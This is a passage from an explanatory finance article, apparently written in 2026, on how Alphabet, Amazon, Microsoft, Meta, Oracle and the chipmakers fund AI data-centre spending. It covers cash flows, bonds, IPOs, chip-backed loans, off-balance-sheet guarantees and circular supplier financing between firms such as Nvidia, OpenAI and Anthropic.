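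Meta's shortfall of $2.1 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026) is small enough that one-off costs may have caused it. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) mentions billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as AI spending. The advertising business is doing well. Meta showed 10 percent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). But capex nearly doubled over the same period, and Meta does not seem to regard the shortfall as temporary. It told shareholders in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises*, 2026).

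Oracle is smaller than the other four and has no search engine or large retail business to help fund its spending. Goldman's 2026 capex forecast for all five companies is $60 billion to $80 billion higher than the other four's combined guidance, which gives a rough estimate of Oracle's capex. The credit rating agency S&P expects Oracle's free cash flow to be negative in both 2026 and 2027.

Microsoft can therefore still fund itself, and Meta almost can. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle need outside money at their current pace of spending. Alphabet sold $41.1 billion of notes and new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its shortfall.

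### What the companies could redirect

Ending **buybacks and dividends** would free about $56 billion a year at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, or 5 percent of the $1.04 trillion that analysts expect the four largest spenders to invest in 2027. Microsoft's payouts account for about $41 billion of that. Alphabet's and Meta's dividends account for the remaining $15 billion or so, at 2025 rates. Alphabet has already stopped buying back shares, so it can't save that money again.

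Ending buybacks also has a less visible cost for existing shareholders, because companies pay staff partly in shares and buybacks keep the total number of shares from growing. If Alphabet had paid its $8.6 billion of third-quarter stock pay in cash, its operating cash flow would have been about $34 billion instead of $42 billion. Shareholders now bear that cost because each owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

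A company can spend its cash reserves only once. If it uses $50 billion of savings in 2027, it has to find another $50 billion in 2028 to keep the same budget. Some of the savings were also borrowed recently. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $32 billion more than it needed to cover its free cash flow deficit. If it spends that money on computers in 2027, investors will have paid for them, rather than its profits.

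Total assets are a poor guide to reserves. Alphabet's rose from $595 billion to just over $1 trillion in nine months, but they include data centres and shares in other companies, such as SpaceX. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mostly from its investments in Anthropic, but did not receive that amount in cash. Either company could sell these investments, but the money would come from outside investors.

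**Cuts elsewhere** could free more money, at least at Amazon. About $28 billion of its third-quarter capex went to businesses outside the cloud, including warehouses, robots and satellites. Halving that spending would free about $56 billion a year, as much as all three companies' payouts. But it could also slow deliveries and weaken retail sales, which supply some of the cash for Amazon's data centres.

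Companies can't easily cut the AI budget itself, because they sign contracts years ahead. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031. This is more than the $924 billion of purchase commitments mentioned earlier, presumably because it includes leases and other obligations. Alphabet can choose how to pay for these commitments, but it can't avoid most of them by changing next year's plan.

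### The chipmakers' profits

Nvidia needs few factories of its own, so it can keep much of what it earns. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, if 45 percent of revenue became free cash flow, which is only an assumption, Nvidia would have about $208 billion a year to invest, lend or return to shareholders.

TSMC and the main memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, do have to build factories, but their sales are large enough to pay for them. Gartner expects memory revenue of a little over $1 trillion in 2027, about five times the $200 billion that all chip manufacturers together, including TSMC, may spend on wafer fabrication equipment.

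Factories also need buildings and clean rooms. Dwarkesh estimates that a factory with $3 billion to $4 billion of equipment costs $6 billion in total, which suggests that a complete factory costs 1.5 to 2 times as much as its machines. At that ratio, the total would be $300 billion to $400 billion, well under half of memory revenue alone. Chip manufacturers should therefore be able to fund most of this layer themselves while prices stay high.

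Memory makers' high profits may not last, because they depend on cloud companies competing for scarce chips. A memory chip probably costs little more to make than it did before the shortage, so most of the rise in its price is profit. Cloud companies pay that money as capex.

If the cloud companies cut back, the chipmakers' cash flow falls at once. Hyperscalers' orders from Nvidia were $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, so a 20 percent cut would reduce its revenue by about $12 billion a quarter. Assuming that 45 percent of revenue becomes free cash flow, Nvidia would lose about $5.4 billion of free cash flow a quarter, and probably more, because it could not reduce its research and staff costs as quickly.

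### When a chipmaker's profit counts as funding

Suppose a cloud company has $60 in cash and wants $100 of chips. The chip designer spends $50 to supply them and makes a profit of $50.

1. **The designer pays its profit to shareholders.** The cloud company has to raise $40 from lenders or shareholders. The designer's profit has not helped to pay for the chips.
2. **The designer lends $40 to the cloud company.** The cloud company can now buy all the chips without anyone else's money. The designer keeps $10 and has a claim on the cloud company for the other $40.
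3. **The designer keeps its profit in the bank.** The cloud company still has to raise $40, although the designer could lend or invest the money later.
4. **The cloud company buys only what it can afford.** It spends $60, and if the designer's costs fall in proportion, its profit is $30.

The cloud company's $60 and the designer's $50 add up to $10 more than the bill, but they cover it only in the second case. In the first, the industry still needs $40 from outside.

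Profit that a supplier reinvests counts the same way as profit it lends. If a memory maker uses its profit to buy machines for a new factory, that money pays part of the year's $2 trillion. If it distributes the profit to shareholders, they might use it to buy new Alphabet shares, but that money counts as outside capital because Alphabet would have to persuade them to invest it.

When a chip designer lends money back to its customer, the risk stays inside the industry. In the second case, the designer has sold its chips but received only $60 from the cloud company's own resources. If the cloud company fails, the designer loses up to $40 that it had counted as revenue.

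### S&P expects deficits until 2029

S&P's August 2026 study of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX covers the same period as Patel's claim. Gibson reports that S&P expects free operating cash flow to be negative at all six companies in 2026 and 2027 and not to turn positive until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028.

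S&P's forecast for Microsoft already looks too pessimistic. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive in the third quarter, and Hood expects it to stay positive until at least mid-2027. S&P made its forecast before Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex plan to $170 billion, and it may also treat leases more strictly than Microsoft does. For Alphabet and Amazon, third-quarter results support S&P's view.

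A company with $180 billion of annual operating cash flow can carry a good deal of debt without being close to default, even if its free cash flow is negative. S&P is watching whether AI investments bring in enough revenue, whether demand lasts, and whether companies build too much.

It also finds the companies' credit harder to analyse because they increasingly use joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that own a project and borrow for it. Some of these deals include a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if an asset is later worth less than expected. The guarantee may cost nothing for years and then fall due just when data centres have lost value. An analyst who looks only at ordinary debt would miss it, so S&P is examining how to treat contractual commitments and other obligations that resemble debt.

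### What the industry could pay in 2027

The four companies' combined operating cash flow was about $700 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Alphabet's grew 13 percent over the first nine months of 2026, and Amazon's grew 29 percent over twelve months. If the combined total grows by 15 to 25 percent, it will reach $805 billion to $875 billion in 2027.

Only part of that is available for AI. Amazon's spending outside the cloud takes about $110 billion a year if it stays level, and the payouts to shareholders take about $55 billion. Chip manufacturers can probably pay for their own $200 billion of equipment.

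The remaining spenders are the hardest to estimate: Oracle, SpaceX, Chinese cloud companies, smaller AI cloud companies, data-centre developers and power suppliers. Their share of the 2027 bill is roughly $600 billion to $870 billion. Some, such as Tencent, have profitable older businesses, while many developers borrow most of what they spend. The table assumes that the group pays a quarter of its share from its own cash.

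| Source of cash in 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 805–875 |
| Amazon's capex outside the cloud | −110 |
| Dividends and buybacks | −55 |
| Chip manufacturers' spending on equipment | 200 |
| Other owners' own cash | 150–220 |
| **Total** | **990–1,130** |

The industry could therefore pay about $1.0 trillion to $1.1 trillion of a $2 trillion bill, or 50 to 57 percent, without outside capital. Patel's estimate for 2024 to 2029 implies a similar share, 55 percent. If the other owners paid half of their share instead of a quarter, the total would rise by $150 billion to $220 billion.

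Stopping all payouts and halving Amazon's other capex would add about $110 billion. If Nvidia also lent or invested its entire free cash flow of $208 billion, the total would reach $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion. Outside investors and lenders would still have to provide $550 billion to $700 billion.

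## Raising the rest from shareholders and lenders

Before a large purchase, bankers draw up a table of sources and uses, which lists what the buyer has to pay for and the cash already available. The difference has to come from outside capital. The table below covers 2027, with $2 trillion of infrastructure to pay for.

| $ billion | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
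| Cash the labs need to keep operating | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| **Total uses** | **2,000** | **2,040** | **2,080** |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 820 | 675 | 535 |
| Chip manufacturers' spending on equipment | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Nvidia | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Other owners' own cash | 220 | 185 | 150 |
| **Total from the industry's own cash** | **1,450** | **1,060** | **885** |
| **Outside capital needed** | **550** | **980** | **1,195** |

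In the low case, the four cloud companies' operating cash flow grows 25 percent, they stop all dividends and buybacks, and Amazon halves its spending outside the cloud. Nvidia also lends or invests all its free cash flow. In the middle case, the four companies' operating cash flow grows 20 percent and they continue dividends and buybacks. In the high case, their operating cash flow stays at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, and the labs' shortfall doubles.

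The labs appear among the uses because OpenAI and Anthropic together spend more cash than they take in. Much of what they spend is rent paid to cloud companies, so those companies' operating cash flow already includes money from the labs' investors.

Analysts expect the four cloud companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, which would be $200 billion more than their operating cash flow in the middle case. Brill (2026), who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, forecasts a similar gap in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, with hyperscalers' free cash flow bottoming out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turning positive by 2029.

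Payouts to shareholders add $55 billion to the gap, and the labs add $40 billion. Oracle, SpaceX, smaller AI cloud companies, data-centre developers and power suppliers must raise the remaining $685 billion, or 70 percent of the gap. Most of the money therefore has to go to companies that lenders trust less than they trust Alphabet or Microsoft.

### What investors supplied in 2026

| Channel | Raised in 2026 | What it costs |
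|---|---|---|
| Private share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI | $187 billion | 7 percent of Anthropic, 14 percent of OpenAI |
| Stock-market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic | $156 billion | About 5 percent of Anthropic, and a stake in SpaceX |
| Bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | $229 billion | 5 to 6 percent a year for Meta |
| Other AI-related debt | $370–451 billion | Up to 7.2 percent a year for the safer project bonds, more for weaker borrowers |
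| **Total** | **$942 billion–$1.02 trillion** | |

Investors therefore supplied about as much in 2026 as the middle case requires for 2027. But not all of this money was new funding for that year's construction. SpaceX also spends money on rockets, some borrowers were probably replacing old loans, and Anthropic has yet to spend most of the money from its listing.

Estimates of AI-related debt issued in 2026 vary by source. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) gives $599 billion up to 29 November, up from $226 billion in all of 2025. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the two measures use different definitions and that the Federal Reserve excludes one kind of private placement. Subtracting the large companies' bonds from either total gives only a rough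 figure for everyone else's debt.

### Selling shares privately

In a private share sale, a company issues new shares to a small group of investors. It pays no interest and never has to repay the money, but the new shareholders own part of any future profits. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the buyers received 6.7 percent of the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at $852 billion, which gave its buyers 14.3 percent.

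Selling shares is more expensive than borrowing for a company that succeeds. If Anthropic's investors earn 15 percent a year, their $65 billion will be worth $263 billion after ten years. A lender of the same amount at 9 percent, the rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, would be owed $154 billion. But if Anthropic fails, it owes its shareholders nothing, so shares suit research that may not earn a return better than loans do.

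*Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, 2026) argued in April that private investors could soon put little more into AI labs. Pension funds and endowments already had a lot of money in them, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments, were close to their limits on any single holding. Anthropic later sold $65 billion of shares, so the limits were less tight than Gee thought.

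Announced amounts can also exceed the cash a lab has received. Gee points out that investors make some payments only if the lab reaches a milestone, such as a stock-market listing. Some investors are also the labs' suppliers.

### Stock-market listings

A company that lists on a stock exchange can sell shares to the public. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion this way, and Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic later reported selling 1.127 billion shares, which at $83 each comes to $93.5 billion. That is 15 percent more than the $81.3 billion first reported, so the banks running the sale had probably used an option to sell extra shares.

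Anthropic's shares were sold at $83 and opened at $111.50. At the opening price, the $81.3 billion of shares would have brought in $109 billion. The $28 billion difference went to the investors who bought at $83, and it cost far more than any bank fee. Companies accept some discount because a failed listing would make later share sales harder.

Gee noted that American listings had raised more than $100 billion in only one of the 46 years before 2026. He doubted that the market could absorb SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI within a few months of one another, partly because index funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins the index they follow. Nasdaq had changed its rules so that large new companies could join its main index after 15 days instead of three months. Gee estimated that index funds and similar investors would buy $15 billion to $25 billion of SpaceX's $75 billion. They would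 have to sell other technology shares to pay for it, and the next company to list would compete for what was left.

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. The company sold them for more than the $70 to $78 it first proposed, and the price rose by a third on the first day. OpenAI has not yet gone public. Gee estimated that OpenAI would need $115 billion to $218 billion through 2029, more than any single listing could raise. The company has since told investors it expects to burn $278 billion in cash, so even a listing as large as Anthropic's would cover only about 30 percent of that.

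### Corporate bonds

A company that sells a bond promises fixed interest and repayment on a set date, and its whole business stands behind the promise. Brill adds up the 2026 sales:

- **Amazon:** $63 billion in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies
- **Alphabet:** $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies
- **Meta:** $25 billion
- **Oracle:** $25 billion

Microsoft sold none. Alphabet's borrowing included a rare 100-year bond that Google issued in February (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*).

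Most of these companies can easily afford the interest. Patel says Meta has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent. At 5.5 percent, interest on the whole $229 billion would be $12.6 billion a year, while Amazon and Alphabet alone have operating cash flow of about $350 billion.

Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but Brill finds this less alarming than it looks because their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. That measure makes companies that buy chips look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, the largest cost of owning chips. The article also discloses that Invesco may own some of these companies' debt. Brill is holding money back because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper.

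AI companies' bonds did get cheaper in October. *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily over worries about its growing debt. The price of insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose sharply. Investors kept lending at a higher price, and borrowers sold $80 billion of AI-related debt in November, the second-highest month of the year after June's $115 billion.

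### Loans secured on chips

Smaller AI cloud companies can't borrow on their reputation, so many offer their chips as security. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them or rent them out. The lender is safe only while the chips are worth more than the remaining debt.

Suppose a company borrows $75 to buy $100 of chips whose resale value falls 30 percent a year. The table compares two loans that the company repays in equal yearly instalments.

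| End of year | Resale value of chips | Owed on a four-year loan | Owed on a six-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $56 | $63 |
| 2 | $49 | $38 | $50 |
| 3 | $34 | $19 | $38 |
| 4 | $24 | $0 | $25 |

The chips always cover the four-year loan, but from the second year they no longer cover the six-year one. Brill reports that lenders now want faster repayment, more collateral, and completed projects instead of construction sites.

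Fast repayment is hard on the borrower. In the first year of the four-year loan, at 9 percent interest, the company has to pay about $25.50, or a quarter of what the chips cost. If rents fall, it may run out of cash even while the chips are in use.

A guarantee can make a longer loan acceptable to a lender. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve finding that chip designers often guarantee lenders a minimum value for the chips. If the designer guaranteed $40 at the end of the third year, the lender could safely make the six-year loan, but the designer would lose money if chip prices fell.

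### Meta's Hyperion deal

Investors can also pay for a data centre through a separate company that owns it and leases it to the technology company. Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, is the best-known example. Meta announced the arrangement in October 2025 and put the cost of the buildings, power, cooling and network connections at about $27 billion. Meta buys the servers itself.

1. **Ownership:** Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the project company, and Meta owns 20 percent.
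2. **Construction:** The project company pays for the campus with its owners' money and with debt.
3. **Lease:** Meta rents the whole campus once it is finished. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it.
4. **Guarantee:** If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta has to make a payment, up to a limit.

In a simplified version of the deal, the project company borrows $24 billion at 7 percent for 20 years, and the owners put in $3 billion. Equal yearly debt payments come to $2.27 billion, so Meta's rent has to be at least that much. After four years, the project company has paid the lenders $9.1 billion, mostly in interest, and still owes them $21.4 billion.

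If Meta leaves, it owes no more rent, and the owners sell the campus. The guarantee covers any shortfall on the debt, up to $10 billion.

| The campus sells for | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $0 | $21.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $15 billion | $6.4 billion | $21.4 billion | $0 |
| $8 billion | $10 billion | $18 billion | $0 |

The owners bear the first losses, a fifth of which fall on Meta. Meta's guarantee covers the next $10 billion. The lenders lose money only in the last case, where they lose $3.4 billion. A buyer might well pay that little, since a tenant like Meta is most likely to leave when there is too much computing capacity and other tenants are hard to find.

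If Meta had borrowed the same $24 billion itself at 5.5 percent, its yearly payments would be $2.01 billion. Meta therefore pays about $260 million more each year to have the project company borrow. In return, it can leave after four years, someone else bears part of the loss, and the $24 billion does not count as Meta's debt.

### Obligations outside the debt figures

Deals like Hyperion make a company's reported debt a poor measure of what it may have to pay. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve count of such obligations at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The companies have more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started, and another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and in contracts that they must pay for even if they don't use what they ordered. Their ordinary debt comes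 to only a little over $800 billion by the end of 2026.

The Bank of England's estimate for hyperscalers is just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes notes that this includes ordinary debt, so it is close to the sum of the Federal Reserve's two figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion off the companies' balance sheets.

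These totals overstate the burden if read as debt. They add up payments over many years without discounting them, and at 7 percent interest, a dollar due in 15 years is worth 36 cents today. Many of the guarantees will also never have to be paid. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, therefore calls its figure a "potential maximum nominal value".

But the leases are growing quickly. At the end of 2025, the five largest American hyperscalers had $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to a count by the credit rating agency Moody's cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The Federal Reserve's figure for the middle of 2026 is at least 50 percent higher, though it covers two more companies.

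Developers borrow for construction against leases signed by large companies. The Federal Reserve finds that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds (which lend directly to companies) hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them.

Private credit may have less room to grow than the bond market. 樊 reports that American business development companies, one of the main kinds of private credit fund, have recently fallen in price. Investors are withdrawing more than they put in, and the funds are limiting withdrawals. A fund in that position can lend to a new data centre only as older loans are repaid. That is a problem for the buildout because developers and smaller cloud companies rely on private credit far more than Amazon does.

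### How much the markets can take

The $980 billion in the middle case is a modest share of the world's borrowing but a large share of the markets that AI companies use most.

| Market | Yearly amount | $980 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds worldwide, including governments | $7.9 trillion | 12% |
| US corporate bonds | $2.9 trillion | 34% |
| US stock-market listings, record before 2026 | Over $100 billion | Up to ten times as much |

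The first two amounts are full-year estimates based on 2026 bond sales continuing at the same pace. 董 reports $6.61 trillion of bonds sold worldwide in the first ten months, and Brill reports $1.9 trillion of US corporate bonds sold in the first eight. Private credit is harder to compare because many deals are never published.

Share sales will probably raise less in 2027 than in 2026, because the SpaceX and Anthropic listings were one-time events. If share sales raise half as much, or about $170 billion, lenders will have to supply $810 billion in the middle case. That is 35 percent more than the $599 billion of AI-related debt sold in 2026 up to late November. The high case requires 71 percent more. In the low case, lenders would need to supply $380 billion, less than they did in 2026.

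AI-related debt more than doubled in a year, so growth of 35 percent looks achievable. But lenders limit how much they hold in one industry. According to the Federal Reserve, AI computing accounted for less than 6 percent of the bonds that safer non-financial companies sold in 2023 and about 31 percent in 2026. A fund that has already put a third of its new money into AI may refuse more at any ordinary price, even if it considers each borrower sound.

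The need may also last for several years. 董 reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that a group of large and smaller cloud companies will spend nearly $4.5 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next three years, or about $1.5 trillion a year. Brill expects borrowing needs to start falling in 2028, but only if capex growth slows and earnings keep rising as forecast.

### The argument that AI will raise interest rates

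Patel and Dwarkesh think that so much borrowing could make credit more expensive for everyone. Their argument starts from the $5 trillion that Patel expects companies to borrow for the buildout from 2024 to 2029:

1. New data centres are so profitable that their owners will pay high interest to build more. Patel guesses that Meta would happily pay 8 percent instead of the 5 to 6 percent it pays now.
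2. The money has to come from somewhere. Savers who can earn 8 percent from Meta will want more from everyone else, so they buy fewer government bonds and lend less to home buyers.
3. Other borrowers then have to pay about 2.5 percentage points more too. Banks suffer because the interest they pay rises sooner than the interest they receive.
4. Governments with large debts have to spend more of their taxes on interest.

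Dwarkesh estimates that interest takes about 20 percent of US tax revenue. If rates rose by one percentage point, the share would reach 25 percent within five years as the government refinanced old debt. A rise of five points would take it above 40 percent, or above 60 percent if the government also kept borrowing $2 trillion a year.

He expects the United States to manage, because it can tax the data centres built there. He is more worried about countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, which collect little tax and have to refinance their debt often. He points to the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised rates sharply to stop inflation. About 40 countries defaulted in that decade, many of them in Latin America.

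Higher rates would hurt AI companies less than most other borrowers, because their equipment has a short life. On $2 trillion of AI assets, raising the required return from 10 to 12.5 percent increases the yearly capital charge by 9 percent, from $410 billion to about $447 billion. Raising the rate on a 30-year mortgage from 5.5 to 8 percent increases the monthly payment by 29 percent. A company that expects a large profit from its chips can therefore keep borrowing at rates that deter home buyers.

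The third step is the weakest. If Meta pays 8 percent, it may be because investors already own a lot of its debt and want a higher return for taking more. In that case, other borrowers, such as a government or a food company, would not have to pay the extra interest. Patel says he is guessing at the numbers.

Five trillion dollars over six years is about $830 billion a year, only roughly a tenth of all bonds sold worldwide at the 2026 pace. But many of those bonds replace old debt, so AI's share of new borrowing is larger. 董 writes that cloud companies and data-centre developers sold about $368 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026. They accounted for about a third of the worldwide increase in bond sales over the year before.

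High interest rates would also reduce the borrowing that caused them. Patel accepts this, and calls the effect on other borrowers one reason companies will build fewer data centres than they would like. Rates could still rise a lot before that happens, but a rate of 8 percent for all borrowers would stop many projects with only average returns.

### The evidence in yields and spreads

Government borrowing costs rose in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) puts government bond yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and 董 reports that some US Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2002. But the conflict in the Middle East also caused an energy shock that year. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the rise in long-term yields to higher inflation and worries about government finances. The Bank of England blames the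 rise in Britain mainly on expectations of higher central-bank rates, which it traces to energy prices and resilient growth.

AI is probably responsible for some of the rise. The Bank of England writes that AI investment increases the demand for capital and "may be contributing" to higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, says central banks are coming to see that AI is pushing up the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows an economy. Neither gives a number, so neither is evidence for a rise as large as 2.5 points.

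ECB president Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament that large bond sales by hyperscalers had raised those companies' own borrowing costs. The ECB found only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds and "no significant impact on government bond yields". European investors had bought the new bonds without difficulty while also buying more government debt.

That is good evidence so far against the third step of the argument, but it can't rule out a slower effect. Investors know months ahead that Amazon and Alphabet will borrow, so yields may rise well before a sale and hardly move when it happens. Lagarde also expects much more AI borrowing, from a wider range of companies, and calls its future effect on yields uncertain.

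A *spread* is the extra interest a company pays over a government bond of the same length. Brill puts the average for safer American companies at a little under 0.8 percentage points, and the Federal Reserve finds it little changed and below its long-term median. Spreads for riskier companies have risen slightly. Lenders are therefore not treating ordinary companies as riskier borrowers because of AI. But if AI borrowing raised the yields on government and corporate bonds equally, spreads would stay the same, so steady spreads do not refute Patel either.

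The European results are also weak evidence about the countries Dwarkesh is worried about. When Pakistan or Nigeria refinances dollar debt, it pays a spread on top of the Treasury yield, so a rise in that yield makes its debt harder to service whether the cause is oil or data centres.

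## Money that suppliers put into their own customers

Some investors in AI companies also sell to them. A chipmaker buys shares in a small cloud company, which then orders chips from it, or a large cloud company invests in a lab that rents its computers. Critics call this *circular financing*, because the money comes back to the investor. The $187 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI raised privately in 2026 probably includes some money from their suppliers, so not all of it was new to the industry.

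### One purchase in two sets of accounts

Suppose a chip designer pays $100 for new shares in a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. The neocloud spends all of it on the designer's chips, which cost $25 to make. That is a 75 percent gross margin, the same as Nvidia (2026) reported for the six months to 26 July.

| Step | Chip designer | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|
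| Designer buys shares | Cash −$100, investments +$100 | Cash +$100, shareholders' funds +$100 |
| Neocloud buys chips | Revenue $100, cost $25, profit $75, cash +$75 | Cash −$100, equipment +$100 |
| **Result** | Cash −$25, investments +$100, profit $75 | Cash $0, equipment $100, no revenue yet |

The designer reports a profit of $75 but has $25 less cash than before. No outside money has entered the industry, but the neocloud now owns working chips. If it rents them out for $30 a year, that rent is the first money from anyone else.

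If the neocloud fails before it earns anything, the designer loses its $100 investment. Its $75 profit on the sale reduces the net loss to $25, which is what the chips cost to make. That is a cheap way to win a customer if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. In a shortage, though, the designer could have sold them to someone else for $100 in cash, so the failure leaves it $100 worse off than that sale would have.

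An investment can also attract lenders. If the neocloud borrows another $200 from a bank and buys $300 of chips, the designer books $300 of revenue and $225 of profit, though it supplied a third of the purchase money itself. Journalists might report a $100 investment, a $200 loan and a $300 order, which add up to $600, but only the bank's $200 comes from outside the two companies.

### What suppliers have paid and what they have promised

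| Supplier and customer | Already invested | Further promises and ceilings | What the customer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion | – | $250 billion of cloud computing |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion | More if capacity targets are met | At least $110 billion of cloud computing by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | Smaller early investments | Up to $40 billion | Cloud computing and TPU chips |
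| Broadcom and Anthropic | – | Up to $42 billion of notes | Leased chips |
| Nvidia and many companies | Shares worth $99 billion | $25 billion more in shares | Chips, in many cases |
| Nvidia and neoclouds | – | $36 billion for unsold capacity | Chips |
| Nvidia, OpenAI and neoclouds | No guarantee payments | $118 billion of guarantees | Chips, directly or through a landlord |

Microsoft paid part of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI in credits for its Azure cloud, according to *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026). OpenAI could spend those credits only with Microsoft. Carpinelli and colleagues write that the investments, made between 2019 and 2023, originally gave Microsoft a claim on about 49 percent of OpenAI's future profits.

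Amazon's figures come from company filings cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo reports that Amazon can own no more than 12 percent of Anthropic, and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. That $30 billion and the $10 billion option add up to the "up to $40 billion" that Gee mentioned in April. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how likely it is to receive the $30 billion. These investments bring little formal control, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners.

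Broadcom's notes let Anthropic postpone its chip rent. This is the most circular arrangement in the table, because Broadcom is lending Anthropic the money that Anthropic owes it. The interest rate on new notes rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "breach period".

Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $99 billion in July, but that includes paper gains, and nearly half was in listed companies, some of which may not be customers. Its cash spending is a better measure. In six months Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies and sold $7.2 billion, a net $35.2 billion. At that pace it would invest $70 billion a year, a third of the $210 billion that the low case for 2027 assumes. Nvidia also spent $46 billion on buybacks and dividends over the same six months. Its operating cash flow of $74.4 billion was not enough to cover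 both the investments and the payments to shareholders, and it sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Some of the money it invested may therefore have come from outside lenders.

Rising share values also increased Nvidia's profit. Gains on its investments were $23.7 billion in the half-year, or 17 percent of profit before tax, and most of them were on shares it had not sold.

**The agreements on unsold capacity** are newer. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent the computers, typically for six years. If another customer offers more, the neocloud can rent the capacity to that customer instead, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia therefore both sells the chips and guarantees rental income from them. Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to hand over to other companies.

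### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI

In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia might back a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio and provide $350 billion of chip financing. A month later, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) put the initial guarantee at less than $120 billion. The signed contracts cap it at $105 billion.

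The cut is smaller than it looks because the guarantee per gigawatt has barely changed. The contracts cover 4.25 gigawatts, so Nvidia is guaranteeing about $24.7 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $25 billion discussed in July. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would add about $94 billion at the same rate.

Several conditions limit what Nvidia might have to pay:

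- **Trigger:** Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by OpenAI, and only for defined parts of the lease and power bills.
- **Start:** Each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to finish in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.
- **End:** The amount should fall over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

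In return, the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in a quarter to $118 billion in October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's share was still $105 billion, so guarantees for other customers must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

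Some announced amounts are not binding. Newton points out that in December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief still described a $100 billion arrangement with OpenAI as a non-binding letter of intent. In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors would provide the money, although Nvidia may guarantee part of the equipment's later value on some projects.

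### Whether these deals inflate demand

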